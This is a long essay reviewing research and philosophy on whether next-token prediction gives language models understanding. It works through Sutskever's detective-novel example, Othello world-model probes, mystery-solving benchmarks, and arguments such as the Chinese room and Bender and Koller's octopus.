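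In 64% of their mistakes, the ordinary networks treated one action as a copy of another, although nearly all their training data contradicted this. Detkov and Thomson explain the difference with a simplified network. If the network is shown each state, it can learn every step as a separate fact. Otherwise, it has to use its internal result from one action as the starting point for the next, which pushes it to represent each state in the same way wherever it occurs. Even compositional training failed on one type of rule, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the start.

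They then renamed about 512 people from the database Wikidata and trained four pretrained language models, with up to 4 billion weights, on sentences about how the people were related. One version of the text named the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other left that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions included simple one-step facts and used ordinary next-token prediction.

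The researchers then asked the models about relationships that the text didn't state. With the first version, the models averaged 1% accuracy on two types of question. With the second, they scored 73% on questions such as who someone's grandparent was, and 45% on reversing a succession from one person to the next. They didn't learn to reverse parent and child from either version, probably because a parent can have several children. In a larger test, models with 4 to 14 billion weights trained on realistic articles scored 81% on the grandparent type of question with the second phrasing and 0% with the first.

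Under the same training objective, these results meet the transferable standard for one kind of text but not the other. This matters for Sutskever's argument because mystery novels also leave out steps the reader has to supply. A model might therefore learn more from a story that withholds a connection than from one that explains it. But ordinary text contains both kinds of sentence, and nobody controlled the mixture the way Detkov and Thomson did.

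The test also differs from a mystery novel because the language models had to combine facts stored in their weights, whereas a novel's clues are in the text the model is reading. A model that fails to recall and combine two facts might still combine them if both were in the text.

Long chains of inference were difficult even for the better method. In worlds where the order of two actions makes no difference, compositional networks trained on paths of two actions got 95% of the missing steps right when the steps followed directly from ones they had seen. When a missing step depended on another missing step, accuracy fell to 49%, and with one more stage it fell to 15%. Training on paths of three actions raised accuracy on the two-stage steps from 49% to about 92%.

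Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, obtained a better result for transfer. They trained transformers on action sequences from five standard planning problems, then extracted from the networks explicit lists of what each action requires and changes. Ordinary planning programs could use these lists to reach new goals from new starting points. However, the training data also included impossible actions labeled as such, and a network that learns only from what people wrote gets no such labels.

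### Do the tests, the data or scale explain the conflicts?

Differences between the tests explain a good part of the disagreement over Othello. Probes identify 99.6% of the squares, but if the mistakes were independent, only about 77% of complete boards would be free of errors. Nanda and colleagues also had millions of games to train their probes. Vafa and colleagues used a harder test. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network itself, rather than a probe, on only 100 examples, and checked how it labeled other games. If the network based its labels on the board, it would always give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and it would not tend to give matching labels to different boards.

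They also trained networks to answer simple questions about the board. This table compares transformers that had first learned to predict Othello moves with identical ones that had not. The last two rows are scores for the random labels, and a perfect score is 1.

| New task | Trained on moves first | Not trained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Which color has more discs? | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| Which half of the board has more black discs? | 96.5% | 85.5% |
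| Does Black have more discs on the edge? | 99.6% | 96.7% |
| Same label for the same board | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Different labels for different boards | 0.62 | 0.84 |

So learning to predict moves helped with all three questions about the board, but not with the random labels. Vafa and colleagues emphasize the second result, but the first is also evidence of transfer. The network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves, scoring 0.46 at telling them apart, compared with 0.63 for boards whose legal moves differed.

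Next-token training gives no immediate reward for distinguishing such boards, so it is puzzling that probes can read the whole board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers two reasons. A square that doesn't matter for this move may matter for a later one, so computing it early helps the network predict later moves. The parts of the network that compute the useful squares may also compute the others. On this account, the network does represent the board but may represent some parts less reliably than others, which would explain why one test finds the board and another finds gaps in it.

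Training data matters too, though its effect is hard to isolate. Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games. It chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and their best probe misclassified 9.4% of its squares, compared with 1.7% for the network trained on random games. This may be because experts' games cover fewer situations. But the championship training set was also nearly 180 times smaller, at about 112,000 games, so the difference might come from quantity alone. Detkov and Thomson's comparison is cleaner because both versions of their training used the same paths.

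Scale explains less, at least in these small worlds. Detkov and Thomson made their ordinary networks 17 times larger, and the networks did no better on the missing steps. Large models do encode the board, though. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven reached up to 99% accuracy when the researchers matched their internal features to the board without labeled examples, and the models had learned similar features. Othello-GPT's board is therefore not peculiar to one small network, but this experiment shows only that the larger models encode it.

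Vafa and colleagues also gave a version of the force problem to three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). For each of five solar systems, a model received 450 positions and the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the remaining forces. The prompt explained that a planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that fitted them were not Newton's law. These models had surely read about Newton's law many times, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied. But the test was small, and newer models may do better.

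Researchers can't easily repeat the Othello experiments with a language model reading a novel. In Othello, a program can supply the correct board for every sequence of moves, and researchers can compare that board with the network's internal numbers. Shai and colleagues point out that calculating the ideal beliefs about a hidden process becomes infeasible as the process grows. For a murder mystery, researchers can check whether a model names the right person at the end, but they can't write down the correct probability of each suspect's guilt after every sentence.

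## Can language models solve mysteries they have not read?

In 2026 the best language model in one test named the culprit in short mysteries more often than the average person. This somewhat supports Sutskever's factual claim that trained models can do the task. But a model can name the right person without following the clues, and most tests let it reason at length before it answers.

### Five-minute mysteries

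The closest match to Sutskever's example is *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022), which collects 191 puzzles from 5 Minute Mystery, a website where people write and solve short detective stories. The stories average about 1,200 words and typically stop when a character announces that they know who did it. The reader then picks the culprit from a list, usually of four or five suspects. Each puzzle has had about 2,000 attempts, and the site counts only a person's first try.

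GPT-4 did little better than chance when it had to answer at once, and somewhat better when it wrote out its reasoning first. When Del and Fishel gave it the puzzle author's explanation of the solution, it chose correctly 83% of the time, so its main difficulty was working out the solution. It still missed 17%, which suggests that some puzzles are ambiguous, as Del and Fishel acknowledge. GPT-4 also tended to fail on the same puzzles as people.

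Two papers from 2026 give newer scores. *Wiring the 'Why'*, an April survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), asked models for only the answer. *AbductionBench*, a November paper by Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026), tested eight language models on 50 of the puzzles.

| Who answered | Conditions | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 24% | Del and Fishel |
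| GPT-4 | Immediate answer | 27% | Del and Fishel |
| GPT-4 | Written reasoning first | 38% | Del and Fishel |
| GPT-4o | Answer only | 39.7% | Salimi and colleagues, April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | Answer only | 42.9% | Salimi and colleagues, April 2026 |
| Average person | First attempt | 47% | Del and Fishel |
| Best language model | Answer only, 50 puzzles | 73.3% | Salimi and colleagues, November 2026 |
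| Ten best people on the site | | 80–90% | Del and Fishel |

With 50 puzzles, the 73.3% has a sampling error of about 6 points, which is too small to explain the lead over the average person. Memorization might explain part of the lead, because newer models may have read some of the answers in training. The puzzles have been online for years, and Del and Fishel released them with the solutions. GPT-5.4's score suggests that it, at least, had not memorized most of the answers.

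People keep a much larger lead on the murder mysteries in *MuSR* (2023), which a program builds from facts about each suspect. The murderer is the suspect with the means, motive and opportunity. The program expands each fact into supporting details, such as how a suspect came to have a key to the victim's study. It also adds facts that look suspicious but prove nothing, such as a suspect's gang membership. Each story has two suspects, so guessing scores 50%. In the April survey, GPT-4o scored 68.0%, the newer GPT-5.4 scored 60.8% and people scored 92.1%.

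### Longer cases

*Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game to test language models. Players receive the evidence one piece at a time, in cases of 1,900 to 4,000 words, and answer in their own words, so they can't guess from a list of suspects. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5%. About half of the improvement came gradually with successive models, and the rest came with models that reason before answering. Models did worse on the longer cases, and even the longest case is a small fraction of a novel's length.

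*TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses much longer texts, taken from the detective video games Ace Attorney and Danganronpa. In each of its 306 problems, the model has to pair a witness's statement with a piece of evidence that contradicts it. For example, the witness might say that the attacker struck twice, while a medical report mentions a single blow. There are about 200 possible pairs on average, so when only one is right, a random guess is correct about 0.5% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, found a correct pair 45.72% of the time. Accuracy fell as the number of reasoning steps grew, but having more pairs to choose from made no clear difference. Including the whole story so far in the prompt, which averaged 44,000 words, helped only the large models.

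Catching a witness in a contradiction is an important part of detective work, but it doesn't require deciding who is guilty. There also seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on this test. *Kierston & KierstonBench* (2026) is loosely comparable. It has 32 crime-investigation and surveillance tasks set in a simulation of Allentown, Pennsylvania, and the best of 16 recent models got full marks on 19 of them. But a mystery novel is hard to solve largely because it is written to mislead the reader, and these tasks were not written that way.

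### Right answers without the clues

The highest scores on whole books are also the least convincing, because the models had probably memorized who the culprits were. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025), inspired by Sutskever's conversation with Huang, tested models on classic mysteries, mostly by Arthur Conan Doyle and Agatha Christie. GPT-4 Turbo named the culprit 83.5% of the time and GPT-4o 82.7%. Models fail on most five-minute mysteries, so it would be odd if they could solve full-length ones this well. Gupta says the models had probably trained on these books and on notes and blog posts about them.

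To test this, Gupta changed the characters' names. Some versions swapped names within a story, and others used the names of Harry Potter characters or film stars. The paper is inconsistent about the effect. According to its results section, accuracy fell when characters swapped names and rose with the famous names, but according to its abstract, famous names in particular lowered accuracy. Changing the names can't rule out memory, because a model could still recognize "Silver Blaze" from its missing racehorse and dead trainer.

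The books cause further problems. The list includes *Crime and Punishment*, in which the reader watches the murder happen. For "Silver Blaze", the answer key gives the trainer, John Straker, as the culprit, although Sherlock Holmes reveals that the horse killed him. Gupta also doesn't make clear whether the texts stop before the detective names the culprit. If they don't, a model could find the name in the text.

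To check more directly for memory, Yuan and colleagues removed the descriptions of the characters and the evidence, leaving only their names. A player usually needs those descriptions, so a model that still found the contradictions without them would probably be remembering the game.

A model that has never seen a story can still use the conventions of the genre. Suppose a mystery has eight suspects, and in half of all mysteries the suspect who seems least likely is guilty. A model that always names this person is right 50% of the time, four times as often as chance. It has to track whom the story makes look suspicious, which takes some understanding, but it doesn't need to work out how anyone committed the crime. An even simpler method is to name the character who appears most often. Comparing models with programs that follow such rules would show how much of a model's score the rules could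 explain.

Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2025), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, point out that human readers also use information that the detective doesn't have, such as an author's favorite twists and how few pages remain. Expecting a twist can also mislead readers. On "The Man with the Twisted Lip", people did worse than a simulated reader that took the clues at face value, perhaps because they dismissed the obvious suspect. For stories written by language models, Wagner and colleagues found signs that familiarity with a model's writing helps to predict the culprit. A test that uses such stories may therefore partly measure this familiarity.

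### Newly written stories

The surest way to prevent a model from remembering the solution is to write a new story. Zou and Xu (2026) did this in *WORTH Benchmark* with two Chinese mysteries of 120 and 134 sentences. Models had to pick out the important clues and say which characters took part in the killings. The first story had six candidates and the second had nine, with three correct answers in each. The stories went online as games shortly before or around the time of testing, so the models may have seen them, though this is far less likely than with Conan Doyle's stories.

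The models did badly. In the second story, 31 of 37 usable answers accused the same three innocent characters, and every one of the eight models gave at least one such answer. Only one answer named some of the guilty characters without accusing anyone innocent. The author had surrounded one of the three innocent characters with suspicious behavior, and another had been guilty in the first story. Models chose a sentence that casts suspicion on a character as a clue 25 times, but none chose the neighboring sentence, which provides an alibi.

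In the first story, the narrator was one of the guilty characters, but none of the 30 answers included the narrator. A convention that narrators are innocent could explain this mistake, but so could the wording of the task. The narrator had performed a cupping treatment that played a part in the death, and the wording may have left unclear whether this counts as taking part. The question about the second story was also unclear, because the story covers several deaths and the prompt didn't specify which ones.

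The first story also gives some evidence that finding the clues and naming the culprit are separate skills. GPT-5.6 Sol found the most clues, an average of 3.4 out of 12, but named the fewest guilty characters, 0.8 out of 3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash found the fewest clues, 2.2, and named the most guilty characters, 1.6, without accusing anyone innocent. This weakens the case for treating a correct name as a sign that a model understood the clues. But each model answered only five times, and the models may have used good clues that were not on the author's list.

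A good author misleads people too, and with only two stories and no human scores yet, the experiment can't show that models are worse than people at new mysteries. As a further control, Zou and Xu plan to change the key evidence so that the answer changes. A model that follows the clues should then name someone else, while one that relies on conventions or on how suspicious a character seems may give the same name.

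### One name in one forward pass

Sutskever's argument is about the probability that a network gives to a name in a single forward pass. The tests mostly use assistants that have had further training, many of which reason before they answer. Asking for only the answer doesn't always prevent this, because a model may reason in text that the user never sees. Salimi and colleagues therefore don't treat a direct answer in *AbductionBench* as a sign that the model did no reasoning. Such reasoning may account for much of the 73.3% score.

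GPT-4o's 39.7% is probably closer to the original example, because GPT-4o predates OpenAI's reasoning models and doesn't reason privately before it answers. It did much better than chance, so a model can apparently do part of the detective's work without writing anything down. But GPT-4o had also had further training, and the test gave it help that a novel would not. For example, Del and Fishel put the list of suspects before the story, so a network can track those characters from the first sentence. In a novel, the network has to identify the suspects itself, without being told in advance that it will need to name one.

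Language models can score much higher when they write out their reasoning, though it is hard to say how much of the gain the reasoning causes. On inputs of more than 2,000 tokens from several kinds of test, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 27.5% with direct answers. It scored 85.8% when its written reasoning took three or four steps, but only 33.3% when it took eight. Harder problems probably lead to longer reasoning, so these groups may contain quite different problems.

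Reasoning can also go wrong at the start. In one mystery about a stolen book, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote out its reasoning twice and reached different answers. In the first attempt, it inferred that a note left in chapter 16 pointed to a boy called Rusty, who cared about that chapter, and interpreted everything else to fit that conclusion. In the second, it relied on the facts that Uncle Ezra had controlled the hiding place and had already staged a fake theft, and it correctly named him.

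A reader of a mystery has to change suspects as new clues appear, and models seem to do this rarely. Salimi and colleagues gave models evidence about cyberattacks in four to six installments and asked after each one which group was responsible. They turned off the models' private reasoning, or set it to the minimum if they couldn't. The model gave the same name every time in 78.5% of 400 trials, and it went from a wrong first answer to a correct final one in only seven trials. Identifying hackers also depends on knowledge of real groups, so models might change their answers more often in fiction.

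A closer test of Sutskever's example would be to give a base model a new novel up to the last page and measure the probability it assigns to each suspect's name. Researchers could then change one decisive clue and see whether the probability shifted to a different suspect. Nobody seems to have published such a test on full-length novels.

### Training models to reason before they predict

Some researchers have made reasoning part of next-token prediction. In 2025, a team at Microsoft and its collaborators proposed reinforcement pre-training, in which a model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning and then predicts the next token. The model is rewarded if its prediction matches the real text, so nobody has to write questions or grade the reasoning. The team trained a model with 14 billion weights on competition mathematics, concentrating on tokens that were hard to predict. On new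 problems, its next-token predictions were three to four percentage points more accurate than those of a model of the same size that predicted tokens directly.

BOW (2025), short for "bottlenecked next-word exploration", adds a second model. The first model reads the text and writes its reasoning, and the second predicts the next word from that reasoning alone. The first model earns a higher reward the more its reasoning helps the second predict the real word, so it has to put what matters about the text into words. BOW improved next-word reasoning and performance on general reasoning tests compared with other ways of continuing a model's training on text.

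Either method would let a model reading a mystery novel consider the suspects one by one before it gave any name a probability. Training could also concentrate on tokens like the culprit's name, which barely affect the loss in ordinary pretraining. But a token can be hard to predict because it takes careful thought or because the author chose it arbitrarily, and extra reasoning helps only in the first case. Both methods also take a lot of compute, since a single prediction may require hundreds of forward passes. And if a model learned to name culprits this way, the skill would come partly from reinforcement learning, not just from ordinary next-token prediction.

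### When a good predictor should stay unsure

A model can read well and still score low, because mystery writers try to hide the culprit. To analyze this, Wagner and colleagues imagine a gullible reader, who follows the most obvious clues, and a brilliant reader, who draws the best possible conclusions from all of them. In Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the gullible reader suspects the victim's stepson, who has vanished and needed money. The brilliant reader increasingly suspects the narrator, whose own account contains the evidence against him.

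A reader who gives 90% to the wrong one of eight suspects and divides the rest equally among the other seven has a loss of about 6.1 bits on the culprit's name. An even guess would have cost only 3 bits, so this reader would have done better to ignore the clues. Wagner and colleagues call readers strongly surprised when their expected loss is higher than that of an even guess. They proved that:

extra loss from being misled + information in the clues ≤ gap between the brilliant reader and the actual reader

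Suppose that the clues reduce the brilliant reader's expected loss from 3 bits to 1, so they contain 2 bits of information. If an author misleads ordinary readers and raises their expected loss to 3.5 bits, the gap between the two readers is 2.5 bits. When the clues are sufficient, an author can't strongly surprise a reader who interprets them nearly as well as possible. So a predictor whose loss stays above 3 bits over many fair mysteries is using the evidence badly, even if most people make the same mistakes.

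The theorem still allows a good predictor to be uncertain, and how uncertain it should be depends on the author. Wagner and colleagues used a language model to simulate the gullible reader and asked it to name the culprit at successive points in a story. Averaged over whole stories, including the part after the solution, it was right about 66% of the time for Sherlock Holmes but only 36% for Christie's detective Hercule Poirot. People were right 75% of the time for Holmes and 66% for Poirot. Christie's clues therefore gave people a much larger advantage over the gullible reader, although only 11 of the stories had human answers.

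Charles Dickens died before completing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and many writers have since supplied their own endings. Wagner and colleagues use the novel to show that even a reader who knows everything about how stories are written can know only how probable each ending is.

Most of the tests count only a model's first choice, so a model that can't decide between two suspects gets the same score whether it gives its choice a probability of 50% or 95%. Next-token training penalizes overconfidence, but an assistant's stated confidence after further training may be much less reliable. When Zou and Xu asked models how confident they were about the first story, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in all five attempts, but it scored 6 points out of 53 in three of them and 19 in the other two.

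## Is good prediction enough for understanding?

Even if a model named the culprit in new novels as reliably as the best readers do, whether it understood the novels would depend on what "understanding" means. If understanding meant only predicting well, Sutskever's argument would be circular. It has to mean something more, such as grasping why a character lied, and good prediction is at most a sign of that.

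*AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) asks its readers to predict the next token of a passage in a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry. It concludes that a system that is very good at this task "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The example shows that next-token prediction can pose arbitrarily hard questions. But the fact that people need geometry to answer them doesn't prove that every system that answers them understands geometry in the same way. "Some sort of understanding" could also mean anything from noticing repeated phrases to following a proof.

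### Replacing a vague concept with a number

Sutskever replied that understanding is nebulous but researchers can measure prediction. The best case for this reply is that sciences often progress by replacing a vague concept with a measurable one that tracks it. People judged heat by touch long before they had thermometers, and they didn't have to define "hot" before they could measure temperature. Thermometers mostly agreed with touch, so they were evidently measuring much the same thing. Where the two disagree, as when a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, we now trust the thermometer because its readings predict how things melt, boil and expand.

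Loss has some of the same advantages. Huang and colleagues found that it falls almost in a straight line as scores rise on tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. A defender of Sutskever could say that loss measures the useful part of what people meant by "understanding", and that the rest of the concept was confused.

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that the everyday concept of understanding is a stand-in for robust competence, meaning success that continues in unfamiliar conditions. People want to know which pilot to trust and which teacher to learn from. A track record takes a long time to collect and may cover only routine cases, so people ask for an explanation or pose a difficult question instead, and use signs of understanding to predict performance. Sutskever's proposal instead uses performance to detect understanding.

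Good prediction is a sign of understanding only when the two occur together, and a student who memorizes the answers to an exam can get them right without understanding the subject. Queloz and Beckmann write that "understanding cannot be read off from predictive success alone". Like Finzi and colleagues, they add the length of a model's description to its loss, but they use the loss on data the model will be given later. Nobody can measure that in advance, so learners minimize the loss on past data instead. If every poisoner in the training novels happened to be a doctor, a model could lower its loss on those novels by predicting that the poisoner is a doctor, but this would not help with the next novel. Testing on novels held back from training exposes the mistake only if they include poisoners who aren't doctors.

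A low loss doesn't show which regularities a model has found. Kepler compressed Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating the most common words. Both methods exploit real patterns, but only Kepler's laws can be used to predict where Venus will be next month. For this reason, Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "shadow" of comprehension and say that researchers should ask what structure a compressor has captured.

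They allow that some patterns in notation may be deep, however. Logicians can define "and", "or", "if" and the other basic connectives using only "not both", written ↑. For example, "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). This notation is very awkward for everyday reasoning, but finding it took real insight into logic. A model that had learned only how mystery novels work as texts might similarly have learned something substantial, even if it knew little about murder.

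### Writers' minds and the world

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. Bill Benzon objected in New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) that this confuses the structure of writers' minds with the structure of the world they are thinking about. In Benzon's view, a model trained on text may come close to the way people think but can do no more than that, because it lacks the kind of access to the world that people have. Benzon also doubted that anyone could combine ordinary people's views into those of one wise person, since flat-earthers and astronomers contradict each other.

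Benzon is right about the distinction, but his conclusion seems too strong. Two astronomers with opposite theories of the heavens would write down the same position for Mars on the same night. A model predicts their journals better by tracking Mars than by tracking their opinions. Text contains many records of this kind, such as prices, test results and football scores.

The objection is weakest against the detective story, because the culprit is whoever the author chose. A model that had captured the author's thinking would have missed nothing. But this also makes the novel a poor example of learning about the world.

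### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argues that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property of being about something, as a thought can be about Paris. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing that look to him like "meaningless squiggles". He follows rules, written in English, for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another, and produces answers in Chinese that people outside can't distinguish from a native speaker's. If one batch were a detective story and the next asked who the culprit was, Searle could give the right name without understanding the story or the question.

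Searle's Chinese room argument is an objection to the premise that a system understands the novel if it has represented the clues and what follows from them. The person in the room could follow rules that keep track of every alibi and still understand nothing, so better prediction does not answer the objection.

The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and any understanding belongs to the whole, including the rules and the notes. Searle answered that someone could memorize the rules, do all the work mentally and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that this person's head would then contain two systems, and that the one that speaks English has no access to what the other understands. At this point the two sides mostly rely on different intuitions.

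In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) uses the words of the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland to point out a hidden premise in this kind of argument. The premise is that the arrangement of symbols (syntax) neither constitutes their meaning (semantics) nor suffices for it. Søgaard considers this an empirical claim that may turn out false, while followers of Searle would probably call it a conceptual truth that no experiment could refute.

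Searle's argument, if correct, applies to every program, whether or not it predicts the next token. Searle concluded that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking", and that a machine could think only if its causal powers matched those of a brain. This would also rule out thinking in a program that simulated a human detective cell by cell.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up each reply in an enormous table. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses it under its common nickname, Blockhead. For Sutskever's example, the table would list every possible novel up to the last page, with the culprit's name beside it. The machine would name every culprit without working anything out. This example challenges the premise that no shortcut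 predicts culprits well in unseen novels. It is also a problem for the definition of understanding as good prediction, because by that definition the table understands every novel perfectly.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build it. With OLMo 2's vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰ possible strings of ten tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Most are nonsense, but excluding those still leaves far too many. If novels have an entropy of 2.5 bits per token, there are about 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ plausible novels of 100,000 tokens. That number has more than 75,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

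Søgaard makes a similar point about real models with a line from Shakespeare, "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou", followed by a blank. People who don't remember that the missing word is "viewest" have to infer a likely word from the rest of the line. Most language models have room to memorize only a small fraction of their training text, so they must usually infer the word too, and Søgaard concludes that doing so requires semantics.

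This reply to Block is convincing, but anyone who makes it must accept that correct predictions alone don't amount to understanding. The argument now also depends on the predictor's limited size and on the novels being new to it. Even then, it shows only that the predictor has found some regularities in novels. A table is the crudest way to predict without following the clues, but a model could also combine scraps of memory with rules such as "suspect the charming nephew", which take up very little space. If semantics means grasping the plot, Søgaard isn't justified in inferring it from the lack of memorization alone.

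Real networks do seem to be mixtures. Beckmann and Queloz call them a "motley mix" of mechanisms, some of which are no better than Block's table. In one experiment they describe, researchers removed the weights that mattered only for a few inputs. The model largely lost the ability to recite text and answer factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically. Even a simple sum can involve several mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's Claude models estimates that the answer is around 92 and separately works out that it ends in 5.

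These mechanisms can also interfere with one another. Some models contain a circuit that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other parts of the network override it when the premises sound absurd. A model reading a mystery might similarly draw the right inference from an alibi and still name the wrong suspect because he seems more like a murderer.

### The octopus

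In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a thought experiment about a system that has only ever had text. Two people on separate islands message each other through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns how the two talk about trees well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other person invents a catapult and describes it. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would eventually give itself away because it can't connect words to the world.

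The octopus example raises two objections. One is that the octopus's words don't refer to anything, however well it predicts. This challenges the same premise as the Chinese room argument. The other is that the octopus will predict badly in new situations, which casts doubt on whether training on text can produce a good enough predictor. Experiments can test this second objection, but they can't test any part of the Chinese room argument. If a model can identify which changes would make an unfamiliar device throw farther, that is evidence against the second objection.

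Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no firm opinion about what the octopus can represent, but they reject the idea that having only text prevents it from representing the world. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes a model's internal states, so a causal chain connects the model to cats. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. And a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about where the messages come from, much as scientists infer things too small to see. Shai and colleagues' networks did something like this on a small scale when they learned to represent hidden states from only the output those states produced.

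Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model, in experiments that Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss. They gave it examples that paired names for shades of red with the numbers computers use for colors, and GPT-3 could then match shades of blue to their numbers. After examples of north and east on a small grid, it could identify south and west. They also rotated the colors and the grids so that memorized pairings would be wrong. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colors and directions relate to one another, and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to something outside ordinary language. This supports Sutskever's claim about color, although the numbers were still text and GPT-3 never saw any colors.

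Many current models also learn from images, so the octopus no longer describes them well. That weakens the objection as a criticism of today's AI, but it doesn't support the claim that predicting text is enough for understanding.

### What would count as understanding?

Philosophers who disagree about language models often mean different things by "understand". One view is that understanding is an ability. Robert Brandom says that a student who wants to understand mathematics should practice the moves until they come reliably, rather than wait for an inner light to go on. By this standard, a model that named the culprits in many kinds of new mystery novels would have part of the ability. It would also need to be able to explain the solution and say who would be guilty if, say, a train had arrived an hour earlier.

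Queloz and Beckmann think this view leaves out the source of the ability. Achilles, for example, was extremely competent in battle, but mostly because of his strength and reflexes. On their account, a system understands a subject if it has a mental model of how its parts are related, and this model helps the system predict and compress. Explaining, handling hard cases and answering what-if questions are signs of such a model. So are mistakes that follow a pattern, since a system with no model tends to fail erratically.

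Goldstein and Levinstein also look inside the system. They collect five conditions that philosophers have set for representing the world:

- Internal states carry information about the world.
- Those states cause the system's behavior.
- They do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- They result from a process of selection, as animals' senses result from evolution.

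They argue that language models meet all five conditions. Training satisfies the last one because it keeps the weights that reduce loss. They admit that the conditions come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They also leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, because that would require stable dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner's definition of a world model fits this approach because it requires a system's success to depend on its internal states matching the world. On this approach, prediction is only indirect evidence of understanding, and experiments that edit a network's internal representation of a game board are much more direct evidence.

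A third approach requires words to connect with things. Søgaard distinguishes inferential semantics, which lets someone infer from "she bought a car" that she bought a vehicle, from referential semantics, which connects the word "car" to cars. Søgaard suspects that nearly everyone who thinks about it would grant language models inferential semantics, and the dispute is about referential semantics. One group of philosophers holds that a name refers through a chain of use. Someone names a man James, other people pick up the name, and a model trained on their writing joins the chain. Others think that only chatbots' words refer, because people have corrected chatbots' answers. Søgaard replies that if a model was already so good that the corrections changed nothing, the corrected model and an uncorrected copy would be identical but could differ in whether their words refer.

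Søgaard's evidence that text can establish what words refer to comes from translation. Models trained on different languages arrange their words in similar patterns, so researchers can match these patterns to extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations between words. But the matching connects words to other representations, not directly to objects such as cars, so Søgaard claims only a weak form of reference on this basis.

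Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding rather than giving a single yes or no. The lowest is having concepts. For example, researchers found a pattern inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they raised the pattern's activity to ten times its normal maximum, Claude called itself the Golden Gate Bridge. The middle level is keeping track of facts, as Othello-GPT does with the board.

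The highest level of understanding is grasping a principle that connects many facts. The main example is a small network that learned to add numbers, with sums wrapping around at 113, so that 55 + 71 is 13. At first it memorized the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it suddenly got nearly all the new ones right. Researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add the rotations.

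These levels fit a mystery novel quite well. A model could recognize that "the colonel", "Uncle Ezra" and "he" are the same man, and keep track of where he was at midnight, without being able to combine these facts to identify the murderer. It would understand a good deal of the novel, even if it could only guess the murderer's name. But combining the facts isn't much like modular addition, because each case is new and the model has to find the connection while reading.

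Beckmann and Queloz call the ability to find a new principle on the spot "fluid" understanding, and in 2025 they saw little of it in language models. Their main evidence came from ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. Models that reason at length before they answer have since done far better on these puzzles, but that improvement doesn't show that they could find the rule in a single forward pass.

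A model might understand a novel in a way that no person could follow. Queloz and Beckmann think people's understanding takes the form of a few simple principles partly because people have to teach it and prove to others that they have it. A model trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop "opaque" understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to explain. If they are right, asking a model why it suspects the butler is a poor test of its understanding, since it might have good grounds and still give a bad explanation.

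### "It only predicts the next word"

People who dismiss language models often make the opposite mistake and argue that a system trained to predict words can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. One response is that today's assistants have had a lot of other training. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, Kelsey Piper shows a small model trained only to predict text responding to a question about who was president in 1880 by continuing in the style of a history book and inventing the facts.

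Readers objected that the other training is only a layer on top of a system that still predicts tokens. In February 2026, Scott Alexander answered them in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* by distinguishing the process that shapes a mind from what the mind does. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a math problem isn't thinking about either. Evolution also gave people brains that learn, and according to a theory called predictive coding, they learn largely by predicting sensory input. A child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but still does ordinary arithmetic. Companies similarly chose next-token prediction as a way to train networks, but we can't tell from that what calculations the trained networks perform.

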